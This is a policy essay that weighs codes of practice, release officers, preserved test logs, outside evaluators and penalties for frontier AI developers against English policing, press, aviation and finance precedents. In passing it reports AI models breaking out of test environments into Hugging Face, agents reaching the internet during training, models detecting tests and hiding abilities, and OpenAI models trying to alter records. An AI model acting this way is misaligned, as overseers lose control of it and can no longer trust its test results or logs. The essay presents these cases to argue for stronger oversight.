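*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examines how specific each requirement should be in legislation, regulations and voluntary standards. A specific rule is easier to enforce and gives companies more certainty, but it becomes outdated quickly and encourages them to follow only its letter. A broad principle lasts longer and leaves room for better methods, but officials must argue over each case. For frontier AI, the paper recommends starting mostly with principles, having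 regulators and outsiders closely monitor how companies apply them, urgently building expertise among officials, and adding rules over time.

That advice depended on several assumptions, including that safety practices were immature and that regulators could judge a company's practices better than they could write detailed rules. The second still looks right. The first is less true than it was in 2024, because companies have since published a dozen frameworks and the EU has a code. A legislature could now divide the material roughly like this:

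| Level | What it would contain | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The duty to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, the power to stop a release, outside evaluators' right of access, penalties | The legislature |
| Code | When to test, who signs, what to record, how long evaluators get | A public agency, with the legislature's approval |
| Guidance | Current test methods and examples of adequate plans | The agency alone |

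An English police officer could disregard the advice to stop and search people "sparingly" without breaching the code, because that advice was in the notes for guidance. This suggests a test for doubtful cases in an AI code. If a company would profit by ignoring a provision, the provision should not be in the guidance.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses guidance well. It publishes detailed examples of acceptable safety plans, but a food-processing company may use a different method if it can show scientifically that the method is as safe. Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies may come to treat such guidance as compulsory. That would matter more in AI, where a test recommended last year may already be too easy.

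Some people who take the risks seriously think legislators should not write binding rules yet. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, complains that the public relies on "faith in the frontier labs", but opposes binding standards for now because Ball doubts that policymakers could design good ones. California's computing threshold shows that this is a serious objection to writing capability thresholds into law. The objection is weaker against procedural rules, because officials do not need to understand how a model works to require a named person to sign for its release and keep the test results.

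Ziosi and her co-authors propose a middle course, in which evidence gathered under SB 53 informs better rules later. They say California still has to increase the number of people who can evaluate models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The third task affects drafting most, because a company could use such a model for months without releasing it, and a code that applied only at release would come too late.

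### Who writes it, and how fast can it change?

A company, a government department, a panel of independent experts or a standards body could write the code. The Home Office wrote the PACE codes, and independent experts wrote the European AI code. In both cases the regulated organisations commented on drafts but did not decide the final text. Whoever writes an AI code should also have to consult the people who would bear the risk, whom the PACE consultation list largely leaves out.

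The knowledge officials need to draft a code may not exist anywhere. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the main requirements of a proposed federal framework relied on test methods and certified assessors "that do not yet exist". It also argued that single sentences in the proposal called for years of work. A code could therefore take effect in stages, with record-keeping and reporting starting at once and compulsory audits starting when there are enough auditors.

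Speed is a harder problem, because companies revise their frameworks much faster than the Home Office revised the early PACE codes. If every change to the code needed a vote, the agency would fall behind, but without any votes it could quietly weaken the code under pressure from companies.

One answer is to make rules easier to tighten than to relax. The agency could tighten a rule immediately, but the change would lapse after six months unless the legislature approved it. To relax a rule, the agency would first have to publish its reasons, consult and win a vote. A hasty restriction could make matters worse. An agency with this power might have suspended all hacking tests in August, as 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to do. But someone would at least have to defend the restriction to keep it beyond six months.

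Not every change should make the code more detailed. American nuclear regulators began with specific engineering rules, which were burdensome and did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident. From the 1990s they moved towards broader principles. Schuett and colleagues point out that these regulators started with more expertise than the industry because the military had developed the technology, an advantage that AI regulators lack.

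### Company rules above a minimum

A uniform code can be partly combined with company frameworks. Under Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, the agency may approve a company's rules only if they meet minimum standards set by the legislature. Some standards would be the same for every company. Braithwaite thought, for example, that the limit on coal dust in mines should be national and not negotiable, and that a mine unable to meet it should close.

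For the rest, he argued against uniform rules. A stricter standard costs more to meet, while the expected cost of breaking it stays roughly the same. At some point more companies choose to break it, and overall safety can fall. An agency that approves rules company by company can ask more of those that can comply cheaply. An AI regulator, for example, could demand the strongest security from companies that already run their own data centres.

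Approval need not be slow. American mine safety officials told Braithwaite they could process most plans in a couple of working days, because about nine-tenths of dust-control submissions were just completed questionnaires. An unusual plan might take thirty days. Frontier AI plans would all be unusual, but there would be very few. Coglianese and Lazer thought the case for advance approval depended on how many sites a regulator had to cover with its resources. This appeared to explain why the FDA, which was short of money, did not approve fish processors' plans in advance, while its better-funded Canadian counterpart did. By that reasoning, approval is easier to justify for a dozen AI developers than for thousands of factories.

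Company lawyers would still spend longer on the wording than any official could, and some would slip in a convenient exception. Braithwaite admitted he had no satisfactory answer. He replied, in part, that companies already find loopholes in general laws because those laws are complex, and that loopholes might be harder to hide in a short set of rules for one company. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports both sides. People disagreed about what OpenAI's framework required even though it was short, but an approving agency could have asked about the ambiguity before the model existed.

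The Act could also provide that any ambiguity in a company's rules counts against the company. It should set a heavier penalty for having no rule on a required subject than for breaking one, as Braithwaite suggested, because otherwise a company's safest choice would be to write no rule.

### A clause that an outsider could check

"We will test for dangerous capabilities before release" sounds firm, but it leaves open who tests, which version of the model they use, what counts as release and what happens if the results are bad. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions like pausing development. A checkable version might read as follows, with numbers that are only illustrative:

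1. The developer must appoint a release officer who has no responsibility for building or selling the model.
2. Before the tests listed in the Schedule begin, the release officer must confirm in writing that someone has checked that the test environment has no working connection to outside systems.
3. The developer must complete the tests, on the most capable version of the model and with its safeguards off, before anyone outside the company can use it, and before it works for more than 24 hours without supervision on the company's own systems.
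4. The developer must keep a complete log of the tests for five years, including failed and abandoned runs, on a system that the model cannot reach.
5. An evaluator chosen by the agency must have at least 15 working days with the same version of the model and the log, and must report to the agency and the developer on the same day.
6. The developer may release the model only if the release officer has signed a certificate of compliance, or if the agency has had the chief executive's written reasons for overruling the officer for at least five working days.
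7. If the log is missing or incomplete, the agency must proceed as if the developer had not run the tests. A developer that breaks this clause must withdraw the model until it complies, and is liable to a penalty of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

The second paragraph of the clause is based on the incidents of 2026, when a misunderstanding left Anthropic's models with an open internet connection. Having to sign gives a person a reason to ask questions, though a signature does not guarantee that anyone checked. The third paragraph covers unsupervised internal use because the more capable of the models that broke into Hugging Face was never meant for release. The clause still would not have covered the agents that reached the internet during training in May, so a full code would also need checks at fixed points in training, as the European code has.

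The clause doesn't ensure that the tests are good. The tests are in the Schedule, which the agency would have to keep up to date. Schuett and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars passed official emissions tests while polluting far more on the road. A model might also show less than its full ability if it detects a test. The Royal Commission on Criminal Procedure had the same difficulty with its rules on meal breaks and lighting. The clause would make it easy to prove that a company skipped a test, but only somewhat easier to prove that it chose a useless one. The evaluator's fifteen days are the main protection against a useless test.

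### What AI companies need from the state

The most direct way to enforce a code is to control companies' access to customers, as China already does. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers of public-facing models able to influence opinion must register them and pass a security assessment before release. The assessment mainly covers content, including whether the model upholds "core socialist values", so it reveals little about catastrophic risk. But China's example shows that a large country can make companies submit models for approval and still have a thriving AI industry.

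*Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) describes the three American state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. None of them requires official permission to release a model. A federal executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government early access to models. But the federal government can evidently restrict a model quickly when it wants to. On 12 June, according to CSIS, it issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable.

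Smaller markets have less leverage. Companies have sometimes delayed new models in the EU and UK or not released them there at all (GovAI report, June 2026). A company that gives up a market to avoid complying does not become safer. Sales controls also don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

| What the company needs | Where the lever is strong | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Access to customers | Released models, in a market too big to abandon | Internal use, and small markets |
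| Public contracts | Companies that want government business | Companies that don't, and governments that badly want the model |
| A licence to develop | Training, testing and internal use | Needs expert officials, and can shut out newcomers |
| Protection from lawsuits | Harm to identifiable people or businesses | Near misses, and disasters too large for any company to pay for |

Public contracts are the easiest way to make a code binding, because a government can make compliance a condition of what it buys without regulating anyone else. That condition is also the easiest to abandon, because an agency that urgently wants the best model for defence will be tempted to waive it for the model's developer, the company that most needs oversight.

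A licence is the only one of the four that applies to a model before anyone outside the company uses it. OpenAI called for licensing in 2023, when the politics were different. A licensing authority would need officials who could tell a good application from a bad one, and they might rarely refuse one because refusal would be so drastic. Licensing individual activities, such as training above a set scale or running hacking tests, could help, as could letting officials suspend one activity without closing the company.

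Protection from lawsuits would reward companies for following the code by giving them a defence if someone sued them for negligence. Companies might then do only what the code required, even when they knew of a worse problem. An Act could reduce this risk by denying the defence to a company that knew the code was inadequate for its model.

An Act could also copy section 67 of PACE more directly. Breaking the AI code would not in itself make a company liable, but a court would have to take the breach into account wherever it was relevant. With such an Act in place, Hugging Face could have cited the rule on isolating test environments if it had sued. This approach would be cheap, need no new agency, and build on what courts already do. Braithwaite noted that American courts had considered the medical profession's own code of ethics in malpractice cases. But it would work only when someone had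 suffered a loss and was willing to go to court, and most breaches of a safety code may hurt nobody.

The closest counterpart to exclusion would be for the agency to ignore test results that a company had obtained or recorded in breach of the code. The company could not use them to justify a release and would have to run the tests again. This works only if the company needs the agency's agreement. Its great advantage over the English rule is that the agency would look at the evidence for every release, while exclusion matters only in contested cases.

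### What a breach would cost

Under SB 53, a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion could pay at most $1 million for a violation, or about ten and a half minutes of its turnover. A European fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times as much.

Neither figure is what a calculating company would expect to pay. It would multiply the fine by the chance of getting caught:

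| Chance that the state detects and proves the breach | Expected cost with a $1 million fine | Expected cost with a $1.5 billion fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $15 million |
| 5% | $50,000 | $75 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $150 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $750 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $1.5 billion |

Suppose that skipping a test lets the company release a model early and gain $100 million. Even if discovery were certain, the Californian fine would deter it only if a court counted at least 100 separate violations. The European fine would deter it if the chance of discovery and proof exceeded 6.7 per cent, assuming the Commission imposed the maximum of 3 per cent. If the Commission usually imposed a tenth of that, the chance would have to exceed two in three.

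Raising the chance of detection from 5 to 50 per cent increases the expected cost of a breach as much as multiplying the fine by ten. Raising the chance of detection is also better than raising the fine, because an inspector who finds a breach early may prevent the harm. California has no systematic way to detect breaches, as Americans for Responsible Innovation complains, so a higher fine alone would achieve less than the table suggests.

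Refusing the company's test results would avoid much of this problem. If a new model were expected to bring in a tenth of the company's revenue, each day's delay would postpone about $13.7 million in sales, and four weeks about $384 million. Some customers would buy later or keep using the old model, so the loss would be smaller. But the agency would check the log every time, and the company would know that a missing log would almost certainly delay the release by weeks.

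Real companies do not decide by calculation alone, because they care about their reputations and their employees may refuse to take part in a breach. Shareholders also bear the fine, while the executive responsible for the breach may already have received the bonus. Braithwaite would therefore have made it a crime for the head of a company's inspection unit to hide an uncorrected violation. He expected a few prosecutions to persuade most unit heads to "put the company's head on the chopping block" instead of their own.

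The state can also raise the chance of detecting breaches by treating companies well when they report their own. In 1979 the drug company SmithKline found contamination in two nasal sprays and recalled 1.2 million bottles. Its executives told Braithwaite they were discouraged when the FDA's press release implied that the agency had found the problem and forced the recall. Anthropic found its three incidents by searching its own records. A code should penalize a company much less for a breach it reports promptly than for one it leaves for someone else to notice.

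### A custody officer for models

The release officer in the model clause would do for a model roughly what a custody officer does for a suspect. Each stands between the people who want a result and the model or suspect they want to work on. Few companies have anyone like this. Across 12 frameworks, the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail.

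Drug companies have long had a similar post. In some American firms that Braithwaite studied, the head of quality control signed a written decision on every batch, and only the company's president could overrule it, also in writing. Presidents seldom did, because losing a batch mattered much less to them than to the sales manager, and they would have to answer for any injuries. This reasoning applies poorly to AI companies because a frontier model is the company's main product, and the chief executive may want it released more than anyone.

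The officer would therefore need more protection than a drug inspector. The board's audit committee could control the officer's pay and budget, and the company could have to explain any dismissal to the agency. Braithwaite thought managers would still find ways to apply pressure, even in small ways such as refusing travel or assigning poor offices, but he had seen independent inspection units win many internal disputes. Custody officers in England also came to approve detention routinely, so an agency should worry about a release officer who has never refused a certificate.

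### Preserved logs

A log of every test would be the AI equivalent of the taped police interview. Logs would be easier to keep than tapes, since the tests already run on computers, but harder to review. Anthropic's records contained evidence of break-ins for months, and the Cardiff tapes contained evidence of bullying for years, before anybody went through them properly. A code that requires logs should also require someone to read a random sample of them.

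Inspectors can check whether a log has been falsified by comparing it with other records. One medical director told Braithwaite that he suspected a scientist of running 10 trials and inventing the other 90. The director could check how many animals had left the store and how much of the drug had been used. Similarly, an inspector could compare the tests an AI company says it ran with the computing time it used. The company could also give the agency a digital fingerprint of each log on the day of the test, which would reveal any later change without disclosing the contents. This would also guard against tampering by the models themselves, since some of OpenAI's models tried to alter records.

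Another of Braithwaite's managers periodically added understrength product to the samples that his laboratory staff tested, to see whether they would report it. An agency could do something similar by giving a company's safety team a model with a known dangerous ability and seeing whether their tests found it.

Complete logs contain trade secrets and dangerous information, as companies will object, so the public should not see them. The agency and the evaluator still have to see them, because otherwise the logs would not protect anyone.

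### Evaluators with a right to be there

The law lets a solicitor attend a police interview even if the detective objects, but outside evaluators mostly examine AI models at the developer's invitation. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free. The investigators also used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. This does not mean METR got anything wrong, but an evaluator that depends on a company for access, money and tools can lose them if the company finds it difficult to work with.

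Legislators have hesitated to make outside evaluation compulsory. California added the requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the bill passed. In August 2026 its legislature passed another bill, SB 813, under which the state would certify independent organisations to test frontier models by January 2028. Companies' participation would be voluntary, according to Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*. Johnson (2026) writes in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of such audits.

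The best-known pitfall of private auditing is that the company chooses and pays the auditor. Coglianese and Lazer expected private auditors to be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors for this reason. The regulator then has to watch the auditor as well as the company. The duty solicitor scheme suggests a remedy, because the police neither choose nor pay the solicitor. An AI agency could collect a levy from developers, use it to pay evaluators, and assign the evaluators to models in rotation.

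Guaranteed access did not make Stephen Miller's solicitor speak up, and it would not make evaluators competent or brave. American meat inspectors were in every plant, but in 2002 federal auditors found that they typically lacked the training to judge the companies' plans for controlling bacteria. A code would also need enough evaluators, and it should require them to report any objection to the agency in writing, including that they had too little time.

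### Capture, box-ticking and large firms

An agency that approves a company's rules may become too close to it. Officials who have approved a framework will be reluctant to admit that it was weak, and some will hope to work for the company later. Braithwaite conceded that campaigners find it easier to fight one national standard than a series of private negotiations. He proposed letting the public comment on each company's rules and setting minimum standards that the agency could not bargain away. Miners had sometimes persuaded officials to withdraw approval of a mine's roof plan. No group is in the same position with an AI model, so the agency might have to fund people to argue against the company. Precise rules also help, because an official who wants to be lenient can interpret a word like "appropriate" more loosely than a deadline.

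More precision, however, encourages box-ticking. A company could complete every item in the model clause and still release an AI model that its own staff thought dangerous. The code should keep one broad duty that overrides the checklist, so that a company could not rely on completed forms if it knew of a serious risk they did not cover. This would bring back some of the uncertainty the checklist was meant to remove, but a court could apply the duty fairly easily where the company's own messages showed that it knew of the risk.

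Rules may also protect the largest companies from competition. OpenAI and Google can afford a release officer, a team of lawyers and weeks of outside testing far more easily than a new firm. SB 53 deals with this by exempting smaller companies from its main duties, but a small company can build a dangerous model. Braithwaite would have let smaller firms adopt a standard set of rules from the agency or copy another company's from a public register, with government inspectors in place of an internal unit. An AI agency could go further and pay for smaller firms' outside tests from the levy on larger developers. A new firm would still have to wait for the results, which could be the most expensive part of complying if it had only a few months' money left.

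## Where does the comparison with policing fail?

The comparison is weakest on enforcement and politics. English courts corrected the police one case at a time, after the event, and Parliament could order the police to change. Neither method suits a handful of private companies whose worst failure might happen only once. The lessons about drafting apply better to AI, although in the United States even a duty to publish can be challenged as unconstitutional.

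### Companies can compete and move

Police officers are public servants, and their forces do not compete for customers, so letting suspects see a solicitor did not put one force at a commercial disadvantage to another. AI developers have shareholders and rivals, and a safety rule that only one of them follows could lose it customers. Developers can also train a model in one country, test it in another and sell it in a third, whereas a chief constable who disliked PACE could not move his force to another country.

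One legislature therefore cannot settle the matter as Parliament did. The EU addresses part of the problem by attaching duties to the sale of a model, so a company that wants European customers cannot avoid the AI Act by training in Texas. These duties do not cover models that a company keeps for its own use. Covering those models would probably take an agreement among the few countries with the largest data centres, and English policing offers no guidance on how to reach one.

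Unlike police forces, frontier AI companies are private and can relocate, and their ability to relocate weakens the comparison more. The PACE codes also covered the Post Office's investigators, though they achieved little there because nobody outside the company checked whether the investigators followed them.

### Two thousand arrests a day

The 43 territorial police forces in England and Wales made 754,046 arrests in the year to March 2025, according to the Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2025). If one arrest in 1,000 led to a courtroom dispute about a breach, judges would hear about 750 such disputes a year. The Court of Appeal decided *Samuel*, *Alladice*, *Keenan* and *Walsh* within about two years, and officers learned a little more from each ruling about what the codes required.

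Frontier developers release far fewer models, so courts may take many years to build similar case law on SB 53. A clean record over a small number of releases also proves little. If each release carried a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, a risk hardly anyone would accept, developers would still have about a one in 13 chance of releasing 50 models without a catastrophe.

A regulator could get round this by studying test runs, which are plentiful. Anthropic found six intrusions in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. An agency that read the logs and published short, reasoned decisions on such near misses could build something like case law without waiting for lawsuits. Those decisions would help less with kinds of failure that had not yet appeared in tests.

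### Harm that no court can undo

Policing does cause irreversible harm, but usually to one person at a time. Quashing the Confait convictions and paying compensation could not give the three youths back their years in custody, and Timothy Evans received his pardon 16 years after his execution. An engineered pandemic could kill millions before any court heard a case, and a company cannot recall a model once thieves have copied its weights.

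This is a serious objection to relying on any penalty that comes afterwards, including the exclusion of evidence. But PACE also contains controls that apply beforehand. For example, police need magistrates' approval to hold a suspect for more than 36 hours without charge. A requirement to get permission before releasing a dangerous model would be more like that rule than like excluding evidence.

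### Could a judge follow the evidence?

An official deciding whether an AI model is safe has to rely heavily on tests that the developer designed, ran and interpreted. In policing, by contrast, a magistrate can judge whether detectives need another day with a suspect, and the judges in the Cardiff appeal needed no special training to be horrified by tape 7.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that the difficulty of assessing AI systems changes in kind as they become more capable. COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to predict reoffending, predicts no better than untrained volunteers. It is hard to assess because its maker keeps the method secret, but a statistician could evaluate it if the maker disclosed the method. Frontier models can sometimes detect a test and behave differently, so even full access to their weights and training logs may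 not settle how they will behave elsewhere. Rost compared only six arrangements, was the only person to rate them, and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. But Bengio and colleagues also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so tests could miss dangerous abilities.

Expert officials are a partial remedy. By early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, and Rost rates the agency's accountability as strong. None of these devices uses generative AI, and the agency's reviewers can still assess most of them because each does one narrow job.

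Judges are better placed to decide whether a company broke a procedural rule than whether its model is safe. English courts have struggled with technical evidence. PACE originally required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they relied on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, the year the Post Office began introducing Horizon.

### Rules that age in months

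AI changes much faster than police interviewing. A detective from 1991 would recognise most of what happens in a police interview today, including the caution, the recorder and the reminder about free legal advice. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If task length tripled every year, it would grow more than 200-fold in five years, which is how long the first version of Code C lasted. METR's later work at Anthropic suggests that progress has since sped up.

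The Home Office could revise its codes from experience because police interviews changed little from year to year. But experience with one generation of AI models may be a poor guide to the next. Even rules about who signs off a release and what they record depend on assumptions about how fast AI develops. Fifteen working days for an outside evaluator would seem very long if a company's AI systems could produce a better model in a week. A release officer would also provide little check on a model if they relied on another model's advice to approve it.

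### When a duty to publish meets the First Amendment

English courts can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with human rights, but they cannot strike it down, and it stays in force unless Parliament or ministers change it. American courts can block a law altogether, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies as well as people from some laws that compel speech. That matters for SB 53, because much of it specifies what developers must publish.

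Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain the three tests that courts use:

| Test | Where it applies | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law fails |
| Intermediate scrutiny, or *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Hard to predict |
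| *Zauderer* review | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law survives |

The result often depends on which test the court chooses, and that choice has become harder to predict. In 2018 the US Supreme Court refused to apply the most lenient test to notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion was a controversial topic. Courts have since extended this reasoning to scientific disputes, striking down cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. But in 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a warning about mobile phone radiation.

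The Ninth Circuit also blocked a California law that made online businesses report on the risks their products posed to children, objecting that it required them "to opine on and mitigate" those risks. SB 53 is uncomfortably similar, since it makes developers publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, a subject on which experts disagree. In a 2024 case about social media, however, the same court suggested that a state could make companies disclose their existing policies. By that reasoning, California could more easily defend making a company publish its own framework than making it discuss risks that the state has defined. American law may therefore favour self-written rules in a way that English law did not.

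The first major test involves a different Californian law, AB 2013, which requires AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued three days before the law took effect in January 2026, arguing that it compelled speech, destroyed the value of trade secrets and was too vague. In March, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He reasoned that the summaries were commercial speech because they would help the public decide whether to use a model, according to the extract published by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). But he applied the intermediate test and warned that xAI might still win later.

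*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit took up xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later. Campaigners who filed a brief against xAI expect the company to lose, but they told Transformer, in *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, that they worried a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

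Legislators can reduce the risk by asking for facts rather than opinions, as Sokhansanj and Arnold advise. A law could require a company to publish which tests it ran, when and with what results, without making it say whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A rule that test environments must be isolated from the internet should be even easier to defend, because it mainly governs what a company does. American legislators chose transparency as the modest option, but a code of conduct like PACE's may be safer on this point.

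### What happened to press regulation

Britain has also had a scandal that met most of the conditions for reform but did not produce the intended rules. In 2011 the public learned that the *News of the World* had hacked the voicemail of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. The newspaper closed, and Lord Justice Leveson led a public inquiry at which her parents and other victims gave evidence. His 2012 report proposed a new press regulator, independent of editors and politicians. Newspapers could stay out, but they would have strong legal incentives to join.

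The most important of these was section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, which concerned the costs of lawsuits such as libel claims. According to Out-Law's *'Leveson 2' scrapped and media case cost laws to be repealed*, it would have protected newspapers that belonged to a recognised regulator from paying their opponents' legal costs, while other newspapers could have had to pay both sides' costs even if they won.

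Section 40 needed a minister's order to take effect, and no minister made one. Most large newspapers joined a regulator that never applied for recognition. In 2018 the culture secretary, Matt Hancock, announced that the government would repeal section 40 and cancel the second part of Leveson's inquiry. Parliament repealed section 40 through section 50 of the *Media Act 2024*. According to the ICO, Britain's information regulator, the bill finished its committee stage in the Lords on 22 May and became law two days later, in the rush before Parliament closed for a general election. That election seems to have sped up the repeal, whereas the 1983 election stopped the first police bill from becoming law.

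The newspapers had a serious argument against Section 40, which could have punished a publisher for printing the truth and successfully defending it in court. The UK government's *Media Bill supporting documents* say it could have had "a chilling effect on the freedom of the press". Guy Black, a Conservative peer, called it "one of the most odious and shameful pieces of legislation" of the modern democratic age. The News Media Association's briefing *Media Bill* (2024) also urged repeal. The association is a trade body whose members publish about 900 titles, from *The Guardian* to *The Daily Telegraph*.

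Others thought the government had given in to a powerful industry. Basha wrote in *Protecting public interest journalism* that it had "slowly shelved each meaningful reform". Press Gazette reports that some peers, including Lady Hollins, opposed the repeal, and that one complaint was of a "wicked" deal with newspaper owners.

Leveson's proposals followed an authoritative inquiry into harm to named victims, set out a detailed replacement for the existing system, and had enough votes to pass an Act. But they offered newspapers no bargain like the one in PACE, because newspapers already had the freedom they wanted and section 40 was mostly a threat to them.

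Parliament also let ministers, who cared about what newspapers printed, choose the starting date. Other sections of the same Act, which let courts award extra damages against publishers outside a recognised regulator, came into force automatically in 2015 and survived the 2024 repeal. But they have not persuaded the large newspapers to join one, so an automatic start can protect a weak incentive without strengthening it.

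### Are AI companies more like newspapers?

On some points that matter for regulation, AI companies do look more like newspapers than like police forces:

| | Police forces | Newspapers | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can they decline to take part? | No | Yes | Yes for the EU code, no for the American state laws |
| Can they object on free-speech grounds? | Not to the PACE codes in any serious way | Yes | Yes, to American laws that make them publish |
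| Can they influence voters? | Somewhat | Directly | Some own social networks or search engines |
| Did they want legislation? | Yes, to clarify their powers | Most large publishers opposed section 40 | Several want a national law |
| Who is most at risk from their failures? | Suspects and victims of crime | People in the news | Potentially anyone |

Press regulation resembles AI regulation most closely in the risk that a government will not follow through. Ministers wanted good coverage from newspapers, and governments want economic growth and military advantage from AI companies. xAI also belongs to the same business as X, a large social network. Section 40 is therefore a warning about any scheme that depends on a later political decision, such as President Trump's proposed board to police AI safety. It is also a warning about offering companies protection from lawsuits in return for following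 a code, since section 40 offered a similar incentive. The warning applies less to SB 53, which took effect on schedule.

In the content of their rules, AI companies look more like the police than like newspapers. A press regulator has to judge what newspapers print, and Britain abandoned press licensing in 1695. No comparable tradition protects a company's freedom to run hacking tests on a badly isolated system. Some AI companies have also asked for tougher rules, which large newspapers did not do after Leveson. That support might fade once the rules delay profitable releases.

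### Aviation and financial services

Aviation is a closer precedent than policing for learning from near misses. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A separate board investigates accidents and has no power to punish anyone. A similar system for AI could help regulators learn from the small failures that come before a large one.

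Aircraft do not behave differently when an inspector is watching, and aviation regulators also depend on companies for technical work. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, two of which later crashed, killing 346 people.

Financial regulation is the nearest precedent for disclosure. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois AI law to federal securities law because both require companies to disclose information and leave others to judge it. Disclosure protects investors reasonably well, because they can read about a company's risks and decide not to buy its shares. It offers much less protection to someone who catches an engineered virus, because that person never chose to use the model that helped to make it.

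### The best case for the comparison

A defender of the comparison need only point to a problem that police forces and AI companies both pose for outsiders, even if the two are otherwise unalike. Each knows more than its overseers, can gain by breaking the rules, and keeps most of the records that would show whether it broke them.

England has unusually good evidence on this problem. Its police worked for decades without statutory codes and then for decades with them, and researchers measured some of the same behaviour before and after the change. Researchers can't make the same before-and-after comparison for press regulation, because section 40 never came into force.

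AI companies have also behaved in some of the ways the English police did earlier. Officers readily gave the caution but often kept solicitors out, much as Anthropic published its risk reports on time but withdrew its promise to stop unilaterally. The comparison would still be useful if most organisations behave like this, as Braithwaite found drug companies and mines did, because the police would be a well-documented example of a general tendency that AI companies probably share.
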